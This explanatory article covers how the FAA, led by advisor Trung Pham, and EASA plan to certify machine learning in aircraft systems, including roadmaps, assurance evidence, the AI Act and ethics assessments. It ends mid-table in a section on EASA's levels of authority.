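# Trung T. Pham and FAA coordination with EASA and other regulators on AI in aviation

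## Trung Pham, the two agencies and their plans for AI

Trung T. Pham is the chief scientific and technical advisor for artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation safety regulator. Pham led the planning of the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which set out in 2024 how the agency plans to approve aircraft systems that contain AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had published its own roadmap four years earlier. Manufacturers sell the same aircraft in the United States and Europe, so a company that puts a trained model in its avionics needs both agencies to accept its evidence.

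### How aircraft software wins approval

The FAA oversees the design, production and airworthiness of all US civil aviation products (Sovero, 2026, *Aircraft Certification*). A new aircraft type must be certified, which means the authority formally finds that the aircraft meets its safety rules. Part 21 of the US federal aviation regulations governs the procedure, and Part 25 sets the standards that large airliners must meet. EASA does the corresponding work for the European Union.

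The US rules for onboard systems are quite general. A system must perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard, and the manufacturer has to show that it does. To do so the manufacturer needs a means of compliance, a method that the authority accepts for showing that a rule is met. For software the usual one is DO-178C, which an international committee wrote and both agencies accept. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, treat it as the classic case of a shared standard. (They are engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace.)

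Engineers start with a safety assessment, which gives each item a design assurance level (DAL) based on the harm its failure could do, from A (potentially catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Higher levels require more rigorous development and checking. Engineers next set requirements for the aircraft, then its systems, then each system's individual software and hardware items. For example, an aircraft needs a low-fuel warning, the fuel system's requirements set the threshold, the software's requirements specify what the program does at that threshold, and a programmer writes the code to do it. An inspector can trace any line of code back through these requirements to the reason it exists. Tests confirm each requirement, and engineers measure how much of the code the tests exercised.

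The FAA has two instruments for design features that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. An issue paper establishes how the applicant on one project will show that a novel feature complies. A special condition is a new requirement for a feature that the existing rules do not cover. Working case by case can be slow. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that type certification of electric air taxis and similar aircraft has historically taken years, and that a bill before Congress would require the FAA to publish a plan for improving the issue paper process. The FAA can also turn repeated practice into general rules. *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the agency proposed adding frequently used approvals to Part 25.

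### Where a trained model breaks the chain

A neural network consists of simple arithmetic units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

A training program, rather than a person, adjusts the network's weights until the outputs come close to the right answers in a set of examples.

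*Roadmap to AI/ML in Aviation at the FAA* (Pham, 2023), a work plan from April 2023, shows the software for a neural network as three nested loops, about a dozen lines long. An inspector can check those lines under DO-178C without much trouble, but nearly the same lines would run a network that recommends a cruising altitude or one that finds a runway in a camera image. The two networks behave differently mostly because their weights differ. Pham concluded that DO-178C can be used to verify that the code represents the network's algorithm, but not that the network fits its training data or that its weights satisfy the functional requirements.

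The FAA makes the same point about requirements. In ordinary engineering, a designer derives each lower-level requirement from the one above it and can explain the reason for it. The designer can't do this with a trained model, where the learned algorithm takes the place of the lowest-level requirements. That algorithm may be a network with thousands of weights, and no one can trace any of them to a higher-level requirement.

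Inspectors also learn almost nothing from a perfect test coverage score, because every input exercises every neuron to some degree. As Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, a single test case can therefore reach 100 percent coverage. Failure analysis is harder too, because engineers normally list the ways a part can go wrong, and the FAA concedes that they may be unable to identify a network's anomalous behavior in advance.

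The FAA expects its general regulations to be adequate for what it calls learned AI, a model fixed before it enters service, but finds the detailed guidance for software and complex hardware inadequate. It therefore treats the model separately from its implementation. The model is a mathematical function and needs new kinds of evidence, while the FAA calls the implementation of that function "entirely traditional". Learning AI, which keeps changing in service, may need new regulations as well as new guidance, and the FAA gives it lower priority.

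### Pham and the making of the FAA roadmap

Pham joined the FAA in June 2022 from the US Air Force Academy, where he was a professor and did applied AI research. He has also worked as a staff engineer at NASA's Johnson Space Center and taught in Houston and in Talca, Chile. His three engineering degrees are from Rice University. He still held the FAA post on February 27, 2026, when the agency last updated his profile, *Trung Pham, Ph.D*. The job is mainly research and advice. According to the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page, the job's purpose is to retain and broaden US leadership in knowledge of how aviation systems may use machine learning.

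The idea of a roadmap predated his appointment. In spring 2022, a subcommittee of the Research, Engineering, and Development Advisory Committee (REDAC), which advises the FAA administrator, recommended that the agency publish a phased roadmap for AI guidance. The FAA's response drew on its work with NASA on autonomous flight. The subcommittee repeated its request, noting that conventional deterministic software can fly an aircraft autonomously and that machine learning can do jobs unrelated to autonomy, such as advising a crew. Meanwhile, manufacturers were reluctant to put machine learning into new products because they could not tell how certification would go.

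The subcommittee wanted to know in what order guidance would arrive for systems of different criticality, different kinds of training data, and updates to models already in certified systems. It added that other regulators' roadmaps had been "vague, ambiguous, and not useful to the industry". It did not name those regulators, but EASA's is the only regulator's roadmap on Pham's timeline.

Pham told Adams in *I'm Here to Learn* that a six-month honeymoon ended around February 2023, when the committee asked what had become of its roadmap. That month he presented a work plan in *Roadmap to AI/ML at the FAA* (Pham, 2023). The April version had a schedule from January to October 2023, ending with rollout. Its closing slides, headed "History of SECOND", compared the FAA's late start to those of Microsoft Windows, which followed IBM's DOS, and the iPod, which followed the Diamond Rio music player.

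The work took about ten months longer than planned. According to *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Pham, 2024), writing began in May 2023. The FAA held an internal review that September and a first discussion with industry in October. It held a second review in January 2024 and a second industry discussion in March, and a final draft followed in June. NASA's Natasha Neogi spoke at an FAA exchange meeting on machine learning on March 5, 2024, the date on the slides for *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards* (Neogi, 2024).

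David Boulter, the FAA's associate administrator for aviation safety, signed the roadmap on July 23, 2024. According to The Air Current, the agency released it quietly at a meeting of experts the next day. The general public received it in August, and Weitering (2024) reported the release on August 21 in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*. In its reply the following January, the FAA (2025) recorded that the advisory committee's human factors subcommittee was "delighted".

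### Guidance first or projects first

By then EASA was well ahead in published plans and guidance. It published Roadmap 1.0 in February 2020 and its first concept paper, which set out what it expects from applicants for Level 1 systems, those that assist a human, in December 2021. Roadmap 2.0 followed in May 2023. Issue 2 of the concept paper, published in March 2024, added Level 2, human-AI teaming, where a human and an AI-based system cooperate or collaborate on a task. In his September 2024 slides, Pham dates Roadmap 2.0 to January 2023 and the second round of guidance to February 2023, both earlier than EASA's own dates. For the guidance, he may have been counting a draft, since his April 2023 plan already lists EASA's guidance for Levels 1 and 2 among its inputs.

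The Air Current judged that the FAA had "long since ceded leadership in AI to EASA", whose interest in the technology matches the priorities of its largest customer, Airbus. In its roadmap, EASA forecast pilot assistance and human-AI teaming this decade and fully autonomous airliners around 2050. The FAA's roadmap, as Weitering noted, contains no prediction about the pace of adoption.

Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European strategy "standards-first" and the American one "applications-first". EASA first settles policy, terminology and assurance objectives, then approves applications against them. These objectives include learning assurance, EASA's term for planned actions that give confidence in a data-driven learning process. The FAA starts with a concrete application, works out with the applicant what evidence would be enough, and generalizes afterwards. Pham had called this approach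 "bottom-up" in his 2023 plan.

Collins Aerospace provided the test case. Its Recommended Cruise Level function, which is advisory and at DAL D, suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot. The company replaced the function's computationally heavy algorithm with a compact neural network. Collins sent the FAA a white paper on the network, its training data and its test results, and the two sides agreed on a means of compliance in an approved issue paper. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) recounts an industry panel at which Kyle Ford of Collins said the goal had been to try out the certification path, not to add a new capability. The process took more than a year of direct work with the FAA. That is a long time for an advisory function, although a later applicant with a similar function should need less.

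The FAA starts from projects because AI techniques and uses vary too much for anyone to fix the necessary evidence in advance, and a single guideline for all of them might not be feasible. It prefers to gain experience where failure would do less harm. On a small uncrewed aircraft, for instance, DAL D may be appropriate even for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control. Settling methods project by project is agile, but the FAA admits in the roadmap that uncertainty about which methods it will accept is a barrier to market adoption. The advisory committee had made the same complaint in 2022. EASA's applicants can read the objectives before they start designing, though EASA may have written them with little operational experience.

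The agencies are closer than the two labels suggest. EASA also takes early applications, through special conditions and project-specific papers called Certification Review Items. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected its first approvals by the end of that year. EASA began by excluding items at levels A and B and every technique except offline supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labeled examples before it enters service. The FAA was also starting with fixed models in low-criticality uses. A company with a modest advisory function could have approached either agency, though EASA had far more written down.

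### What the FAA planned and what has appeared

The FAA's roadmap includes a schedule for turning lessons from projects into guidance that the next company can use. A strategy of learning from projects depends on this step.

| Planned document | Purpose | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Policy statement | Tell applicants to disclose AI use and discuss a certification path early | Draft by end of 2024 |
| Policy memo | List considerations as a starting point for issue papers | Draft by end of 2024 |
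| Certification position papers | Record stable policy for particular uses, drawn from several issue papers | First quarter of 2026 |
| Advisory circulars | Give general guidance, harmonized with other authorities | No date |

As of early December 2026, none of these is publicly known to have appeared, but the evidence is limited. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on September 28, 2026, but it would not show a draft that had opened and closed earlier. Final documents go into a separate database, the Dynamic Regulatory System, so a memo could be there unnoticed.

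At a webinar in August 2024, Pham announced that the FAA would release a technical concept paper "in the near future", according to *Webinar Taps FAA Chief Scientist for Perspective on Assuring Safety of AI/ML* (2024) from RTCA, the US body that publishes DO-178C. No such paper is publicly known. In May 2025, Pham spoke in Paris at a workshop of the International Civil Aviation Organization. The roadmap slides in his *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems* (2025) were nearly word for word the same as those from the previous September.

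Some of the plan has gone ahead. The FAA held another roadmap and technical exchange meeting in August 2025, where NASA presented the work in *AI Verification Tools* (Agogino, 2025). Research has also continued. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a final report on work done between 2021 and 2024, evaluates current methods of verification and validation. But a research report does not give an applicant an accepted means of compliance, and neither does the FAA's interest in using AI for its own certification work, which Administrator Bryan Bedford described in November 2026, as reported in *Bedford* (Daleo, 2026).

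The FAA called its roadmap a living document and planned periodic updates, but as far as is publicly known it is still at Version I. EASA has been slow with its roadmap too. It undertakes to amend the document once a year, but its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* page still presents Roadmap 2.0. EASA has made progress in other documents, however. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes its first proposal for AI rules, from November 2025, and a new issue of its concept paper, from June 2026. The known route for a US applicant is still the one Collins used, an issue paper negotiated for a single project. In 2024 the FAA thought that harmonized methods for high-criticality learned AI might be possible in three to five years, which means 2027 at the earliest.

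## What evidence shows that a trained model is safe

A manufacturer can use DO-178C to show that avionics code runs a neural network as designed, but the manufacturer must also show that the network performs its intended function. EASA asks for evidence from every stage of the network's development, while the FAA puts more weight on measuring the finished network. In practice, the two approaches overlap considerably.

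### EASA's W-shaped process

Under EASA's definition of learning assurance, the developer must find and correct errors in the learning process, and the trained product must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance. The product must also generalize, which means performing well on inputs outside its training data, and be robust to noise and unusual conditions. EASA applies these requirements to an "AI/ML constituent", which contains the trained model and the ordinary software or hardware that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs.

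Engineers usually draw aircraft development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side, testing each level against its requirements. In 2020, a research project that EASA ran with the Swiss company Daedalean adapted the V to machine learning, which produced EASA's W-shaped process. At the middle peak of the W, the trained model has passed its checks on ordinary computers, and at the far end it has also passed its checks in the avionics.

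Developers derive the constituent's requirements from the safety assessment and the requirements of the surrounding system. They also define the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the constituent should work. For a network that finds runways in camera images, the domain might set limits on distance, daylight and visibility. Much of the later evidence depends on this definition, since a test result means little until the range of relevant inputs is specified.

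Training data determine much of the behavior that detailed requirements would specify in ordinary software. Developers therefore specify how complete, accurate and correctly labeled the data must be, and verify the data against that specification. They split the data into a training set, a validation set for comparing candidate models, and a test set that they keep out of training. Without that separation, a network could score well on the test by memorizing the answers. The data must also represent the whole domain in which the model will operate, because a high score on images of dry runways at noon is no evidence that the model works in rain or at dusk.

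**Training.** Developers choose a type of model and the metrics for judging it, then train it. They document the whole pipeline so that an auditor can trace each version of the model back to its data and training run. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, they have to qualify the training software (show that the tool is dependable) only if they claim certification credit for it. EASA prefers that they rely on it as little as possible and focus on the fixed model that training produces.

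**Verification of the trained model.** Developers measure performance on the independent test data. They also have to provide generalization bounds, which limit how much worse the model could do in service than it did in development. Such a bound has the form

error in service ≤ error measured in development + margin

and holds with a stated probability, provided that the data resemble the conditions in service. More data make the margin smaller. In bounds calculated from training data, a more complex model usually makes it larger, and for big networks the result can be too loose to be useful. Developers therefore combine theoretical bounds with extensive tests on varied and difficult data. In flight tests that Daedalean carried out with the FAA, a network identified runways from its training data and also runways it had not been trained on, according to AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint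 Research Project with the FAA*. For robustness, developers disturb the inputs slightly, add noise and try adverse conditions.

EASA's explainability objectives serve two groups. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators need technical detail about how inputs lead to outputs, such as a heatmap of the parts of an image that most affected a result. Pilots need a much shorter explanation, in time to act on it. When full insight into the model isn't possible, EASA expects additional safety measures for the remaining risk.

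Developers usually train a network on powerful computers, with software that would be unsuitable in an aircraft. They then convert it to run on much smaller avionics hardware, perhaps storing each weight with fewer digits. They have to document such changes and show that the converted model still behaves as the original did.

Developers check the converted model on its target hardware, then test the complete system against the original requirements. If they later change the hardware or software platform, the earlier approval does not automatically carry over, so they have to analyze the effect of the change and decide which objectives to check again.

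By 2023, EASA had begun applying its first two concept papers to certification projects, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0*. But EASA concedes in its 2024 concept paper that current technology may fall short of some objectives. It backed a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval, on practical methods for three of the hardest problems: generalization, data completeness and robustness.

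### The FAA's two steps

The FAA's method starts from the fact that a trained network is a mathematical function, however it came about:

y = F(x, w)

Here x is the input, y is the output and w is the set of weights. The weights don't change after training ends, so the same input always gives the same output. Pham accordingly described learned AI in 2024 as producing deterministic algorithms. The applicant first shows that the function F meets its requirements, then uses ordinary software methods to show that the avionics compute F.

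Pham told Adams that the engineering question for a trained model, as for any other component, is whether its minimum performance meets expectations. In meetings with industry, the FAA has presented six characteristics for answering that question. The right-hand column below gives the closest EASA objective to each, but the comparison is rough because the agencies have not published a mapping.

| FAA characteristic | Meaning | Closest EASA objective |
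|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the modeling data | Performance metrics |
| Behavior | What the model outputs inside its operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Robustness in abnormal situations |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in predictions | Generalization bounds |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is | Generalization bounds |
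| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes | Robustness to small disturbances |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid input values | Data quality and representativeness |

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA expects each applicant to turn these characteristics into requirements for its own system and provide evidence that the deployed system meets them. Explainability is not on the list, and Pham's answer to Adams suggests why. Developers have struggled to describe a network as an engineering component without an explanation of how it works, so the FAA is analyzing the data to obtain the missing characteristics, using measurement for some of what EASA gets from explanation.

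Data completeness may be the hardest item in the table. In his 2025 slides, Pham shows a domain with a gap in its data and another with too many samples from one region, which can shift the model. Both problems are easy to see in a two-dimensional drawing. But a camera image has thousands of pixels, so nobody can inspect the space of possible images for gaps. Pham told Adams that the data have to be complete but "nobody knows how to assure that completeness requirement".

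The FAA calls the software step entirely traditional, but a model can change slightly when engineers move it to avionics hardware. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that engineers have to check the model's fidelity to the trained version after integration, because they cannot do so by checking each software or hardware item separately. This is why EASA's W-shaped process has a separate stage for the installed model.

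### Intent, correctness and innocuity

The FAA has also worked with NASA and industry on a more general framework, the Overarching Properties. An applicant would argue that a system has three properties, with a degree of rigor that matches the risk:

- **Intent:** the defined behavior is the behavior that the aircraft needs.
- **Correctness:** the system does what the definition requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
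- **Innocuity:** anything in the system beyond what the definition requires has no unacceptable effect.

This gives applicants another way to make their case when they can't follow the usual development steps. For a network that suggests altitudes, they would argue for intent by showing that the requirements describe a useful and safe suggestion, and they would use test results to support correctness.

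The FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI. In ordinary software, an inspector can look for code that no requirement explains and ask the programmer to remove or justify it, but this doesn't work for a neural network because every weight may contribute to both wanted and unwanted behavior. The FAA therefore planned research into the kinds of aberrant behavior that learned models show, with a target of late 2025.

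The FAA is also interested in runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks the network's output in flight and switches to a backup if the output crosses a limit. But it asks why the backup isn't the primary system if it can guarantee safe performance. A plausible answer is that the backup is safe but less capable, though the applicant would still have to show that the monitor switches in time.

In a research report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues tried out the framework on an AI-assisted system that lines an aircraft up with a runway. They built arguments from explicit premises and assessed safety at several levels to find failure conditions inherent in machine learning. The FAA has not made the framework a general means of compliance for trained models.

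### One small network in practice

For the Recommended Cruise Level project, at DAL D, the applicant, Collins, submitted a white paper describing the network's architecture and operational design domain. The paper explained how Collins collected and curated the training data, and which tools and settings it used in training. It also gave test results for accuracy, reliability and compliance with the function's requirements.

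The approved issue paper applies to several Technical Standard Orders, which are FAA minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment. The FAA required the usual assurance for the network even though it was only one component of a larger program. Kyle Ford of Collins was comfortable with this. At the panel Evans covered, he said Collins verifies a feature by its behavior and its effect on safety, whether or not it contains a neural network.

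For this function, the FAA's characteristics translate into fairly concrete questions. How far is the suggested altitude from the right one? How much does it change when an input changes slightly? Do the data cover the flights the aircraft will make? What does the network output when an input is out of range?

EASA would ask for much the same evidence, along with proof that the test data were independent, records connecting the installed model to its training run, and an explanation that a pilot can use. Collins had already documented its data and training for the FAA, so it would have had a start on the records.

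The Collins project was an easy case, partly because of its low criticality and partly because the network replaced a conventional algorithm. That algorithm can presumably still calculate the right altitude for any valid input, so engineers can generate as many test cases as they like and know the answer to each. No algorithm can supply the answers for a network that detects runways in images. People have to collect and label the images, and they will miss some combinations of weather, lighting and pavement. The FAA wants to study three uses of AI: solving equations quickly, recognizing features in an image, and perceiving the surroundings. The Collins project gives it experience with only the first.

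### Does process evidence say too little?

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that ED-324 / ARP6983, the draft joint standard for machine learning in aviation, emphasizes the development process more than evaluation of the deployed model. Like EASA's guidance, the draft uses learning assurance and a W-shaped process, so the concern is also relevant to EASA's approach.

The FAA has a point, because a team can follow every step and still end up with a poor network. Nobody can trace the weights back to requirements, so a reviewer can learn less about the product from the training records than from a programmer's records.

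In addition to process evidence, EASA requires evidence about the model itself: performance metrics, independent test data, generalization bounds and robustness tests. In a September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested asking applicants how they had verified the model's performance, generalization and robustness. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, also describes the joint standard's approach as performance-based.

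The FAA also considers the development process. Pham's 2024 and 2025 slides required applicants to demonstrate software development assurance at the item, system and aircraft levels. The 2025 slides also made the developers of training software responsible for "Learning Assurance", EASA's term. AVweb reported that the FAA used its project with Daedalean to assess the W-shaped process as a possible input to its certification policy.

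A simple calculation shows why the FAA can't do without process evidence. (It is an illustration, and neither agency has set these numbers as a requirement.) Suppose a network passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of such a clean run would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about 5 percent. The tests therefore support a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence.

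This holds only for conditions like those tested. If all 3,000 tests took place in clear weather, they don't support a figure for fog. The tests must also be independent, and 3,000 consecutive frames from one landing video are closer to a single test. Nobody can establish either point by examining the deployed network. A reviewer needs facts about the process, namely where the test data came from, how the developers chose them, and whether any leaked into training. Two of the FAA's six characteristics, precision and data completeness, also require access to the modeling data.

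The objection is a good one against process records offered alone, but EASA does not accept them alone. Pham and EASA still differ on how far evidence about a model can be separated from evidence about how it was developed. Pham holds that verification of an item's requirements should be independent of how the developer chose to build it, while EASA holds that a model's behavior "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it".

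The disagreement would matter most for a company that buys a trained network from a supplier who keeps the training data secret. The FAA's roadmap proposes an industry standard for black-box validation of learned models where such testing is adequate. Such a standard might help the company in the United States, though the company would still have to address data completeness. It would have great difficulty meeting EASA's data objectives.

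### Fixed models and low criticality first

Both agencies are starting with fixed models, but a manufacturer may still collect data in flight and train a better version. The FAA requires safety assurance for each new version before release. This could limit how often a company updates its model.

If a model keeps learning in service, nobody can approve each version, because there may be a new one on every flight. The applicant would have to assure the learning process, perhaps with active monitoring or recurrent certification. In the interview with Adams, Pham compared the problem to adaptive flight control, where engineers examine the rule that adjusts the controller because some adaptive controllers fluctuate too badly to be usable. The FAA was studying learning algorithms in the same way but had reached no clear conclusion.

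The agencies also keep the existing methods of system safety, including DALs. EASA leaves the principles of safety and security assessment unchanged and adds guidance for AI. The FAA expects to apply conventional standards for system safety, human factors and software as far as it can.

EASA's initial exclusion of levels A and B comes from Issue 2 of its concept paper (March 2024). It applies to the level of each hardware or software item (the IDAL) inside an AI/ML constituent. EASA excluded these levels because there is little operational experience with the guidance and because some of the hardest objectives have no anticipated means of compliance yet at the highest levels. For unsupervised learning, where the training data have no labels, EASA accepts only level D.

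In conventional designs, engineers can sometimes assign an item a lower level because another part of the system would contain its failure. Issue 2 does not allow that reduction for items inside an AI/ML constituent, which prevents engineers from using it to get around the limit. EASA plans to revisit the rule as it gains experience.

The next issue is less certain to keep the exclusion of levels A and B. When EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 3 for comment in June 2026, it announced additions on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), symbolic AI (explicit rules and logic) and advanced automation. The announcement contains nothing about criticality limits, and EASA was still calling the text a proposal in September. The March 2024 statement of the exclusion is therefore still the clear one.

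The FAA's roadmap has no equivalent ban and states only a preference for starting where failure would do less harm. The draft joint standard stops at level C, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that its drafters have not agreed on initial guidance for levels A or B.

Testing alone is unlikely to qualify a model for those levels. The usual limit for catastrophic failures on an airliner is about one per billion flight hours. By the same arithmetic, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion failure-free hours to support that figure. The FAA's 2026 research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, calls for better ways to manage uncertainty in models and recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

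## Legal authority, ethics and the role of the human

EASA asks applicants about safety, privacy, unfair bias and pilots' attachment to a machine, while the FAA confines itself to safety. Much of the difference comes from the law each agency works under, and some from how each describes the relation between a pilot and a computer.

### How the AI Act reaches aircraft

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 1, 2024, sets strict rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Chapter III, Section 2 contains the technical requirements, including risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. Unlike makers of high-risk medical devices, aircraft makers do not have to meet these requirements directly, because civil aviation is on a separate list of products (Annex I, Section B) to which only a few of the Act's articles apply.

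One of these is Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. Under the *EU AI Act*, the high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account" when the European Commission adopts aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components. This duty binds the rule-writers, so it affects applicants only once new rules appear. They can take a requirement into account and still adapt it to aircraft. Aviation keeps its own authorities and procedures for assessment and enforcement.

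In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with the Digital Omnibus, which postponed many of the high-risk duties. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the high-risk rules for regulated products start on August 2, 2028. The delay has little effect on aviation, because most of those rules never applied to aircraft directly. Article 108 has applied since July 27, 2026, six days before the Act's general start date. The Omnibus sets no deadline for writing the requirements into aviation rules, although the deadline for machinery, which it moved onto the same list as aviation, is August 2, 2028.

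In 2023, EASA expected the draft Act to affect rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and uncrewed aircraft. The Omnibus also extends the duty to rules on aircrew, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers, by adding the same paragraph to seven more articles of the aviation regulation. This changes little for a company that makes avionics, because Article 108 already covered aircraft design.

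A new definition of "safety component" could matter more to such a company. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The European Union explains in the preamble that systems meant only for user assistance or performance optimization have no safety function. Collins's altitude recommender is meant to improve efficiency and is only at DAL D, so it might fall outside Article 108, though EASA could still regulate it under ordinary aviation law. Article 108 would probably cover a runway detector that a crew relies on to land.

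### EASA's first proposal and the missing second one

EASA is responding to the Act through rulemaking task RMT.0742. The terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the work into four parts. EASA will write a general framework, then the means of compliance and guidance for it. It will also adapt the existing rules for the fields that Article 108 covers, and for others such as aerodromes. The list of regulations and frameworks to amend has 17 entries, from initial airworthiness to ground handling.

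On November 10, 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which covers the general framework and its guidance. EASA describes the notice as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, its overall framework for safety, security, ethics and human factors. The specifications respond to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported a three-month comment period.

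EASA explained the proposal in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. The proposal classifies AI systems by how much authority they have and adjusts the assurance requirements to the harm a failure could do. As in its 2024 concept paper, EASA would at first limit how critical an AI system may be and would not allow systems to learn in service.

These specifications are generic, and EASA planned a second NPA for 2026 to link them to the existing aviation regulations. In its September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and did not list a second one. None is publicly known to have appeared by early December. A manufacturer applying now therefore still depends on special conditions and the concept papers, as it did before the AI Act.

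### The FAA's safety-only mandate

The FAA puts the ethical use of AI outside the scope of its roadmap, and the societal aspects of AI outside its authority. It ties the scope to its authority "to promote safe flight of civil aircraft", a phrase that follows the federal statute under which it writes safety rules. The boundary is slightly unclear, because one of the roadmap's guiding principles includes addressing ethical considerations, "particularly those that may affect safety". The FAA seems to mean that it will deal with an ethical problem when it is also a safety problem.

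Pham gave Adams a further reason in 2024. He said the FAA respected the ethical concerns in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had issued in October 2023, and compared the order to the EU's AI Act. He said responsibility for regulating AI use had gone to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with a small portion going to the FAA, which could consider only aviation safety.

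President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The FAA's position still holds because it is based on the agency's statutory authority, which a president can't enlarge by withdrawing an order. The roadmap cites the order mainly as national context.

Pham's account of who handles everything else has held up less well. Even in 2024, NIST was an odd counterpart to a regulator, because it writes standards and does not approve products. The roadmap credits NIST only with a risk management framework and work on further standards. NIST's assignment ended with the order, and the FAA's limit remains without the division of labor that Pham used to explain it.

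### Two airports in Houston

Adams also asked Pham why the FAA had not followed EASA into ethics. Pham's answer can be set out in steps:

1. The FAA has authority over safety in aviation and nothing wider.
2. Whether unequal accuracy is an ethical problem depends on the use. If police use facial recognition to identify suspects, and it works worse for one group, innocent people in that group suffer.
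3. An aircraft can use the same technique to recognize airports, so that a pilot doesn't land at the wrong one. Nobody is wronged if the system treats Houston's Hobby airport differently from George Bush Intercontinental.
4. Safety requires that the system reach a minimum performance.
5. Once it does, the FAA doesn't know whether it has the authority to make the developer equalize the recognition rates.

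Pham left the last point open and called it "an ongoing debate". He doubted the FAA's power to require equality but did not deny it.

The argument works well for airports. Suppose the minimum is 99 percent, and the system recognizes Bush 99.9 percent of the time and Hobby 99.2 percent, so both airports pass. (These figures and those for the health monitor below are invented.) The developer could equalize the rates by making the system worse at Bush, which would help nobody.

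But the minimum has to apply to each airport separately. If 95 percent of the flights go to Bush, a system that recognizes Hobby only 90 percent of the time still averages

0.95 × 99.9 + 0.05 × 90 ≈ 99.4 percent

and would pass a test of the average. Pham didn't tell Adams which kind of minimum he had in mind. Only the separate one protects the pilots who fly to Hobby.

The argument gets harder when the system recognizes people. The roadmap gives the example of a pilot health monitor that works better for some ethnic groups than for others. The FAA rightly treats this as a safety matter, since a monitor that misses a pilot's collapse endangers everyone on board. The monitor's designer must show that it works across the whole community of pilots "without unfair advantages".

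Those last words seem to require more than Pham's minimum. If the monitor must catch 95 percent of medical emergencies, and it catches 99 percent in one group and 96 percent in another, it meets the minimum for both. The FAA doesn't define "unfair advantage," so it is unclear whether the first group has one. The FAA may only have meant that the minimum applies to every group, in which case the roadmap is consistent with Pham's view.

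False alarms are a better test of where the FAA's authority ends. A monitor might catch emergencies equally well in every group but wrongly flag healthy pilots from one group three times as often. The false alarms would reduce safety somewhat, because they distract crews and may teach them to ignore the monitor, but most of the harm would fall on the flagged pilots, who may face extra medical checks or lose work. The FAA could set a maximum false alarm rate on safety grounds. If every group's rate were below that maximum, then under Pham's reasoning the FAA would have no clear authority over the remaining difference between groups.

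European law covers that gap, at least on paper. For high-risk systems, the AI Act calls for examining biases that could affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Of these concerns, the FAA's mandate covers only safety.

### EASA's ethics-based assessment

EASA's interest in ethics predates the AI Act. In 2019, a European Commission expert group published seven requirements for trustworthy AI. They were not binding, but EASA adopted the approach for aviation. It reasoned that people can consider AI trustworthy only if it is developed and used in ways that respect widely shared ethical values. EASA's 2024 concept paper includes an ethics-based assessment alongside the safety and security assessments.

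A November 2025 slide by Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists the subjects of the assessment: human attachment, the privacy of personal data, unfair bias, societal impact, environmental impact, gaps in competency, and the risk of de-skilling, where people lose abilities because a machine does the work. Some apply from Level 1, and others only from Level 2. The slide also links the assessment to the AI Act's articles on risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight.

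The FAA would recognize several of these subjects under other names. Losing the ability to land by hand is a safety problem for pilots in any country, and the FAA would treat it under human factors and training. Unfair bias falls under safety assurance when it makes a system work badly for some pilots. The agencies differ on privacy and societal impact, because a health monitor could be safe and still leak a pilot's medical data.

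According to Waller, EASA was moving overreliance on AI from the ethics assessment to human factors, where an FAA engineer would look for it. For many systems, the rest of the ethics assessment should be short. A network that finds runways in camera images, for example, collects little personal data and makes no decisions that could treat ethnic groups unequally.

### Levels of authority

EASA sorts AI systems by their relation to the human user. The descriptions below follow EASA's September 2026 paper. For the sublevels, they follow the explanation that Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez gave Halldale.

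| Level | What the system does | Sublevels |
|---|---|---|
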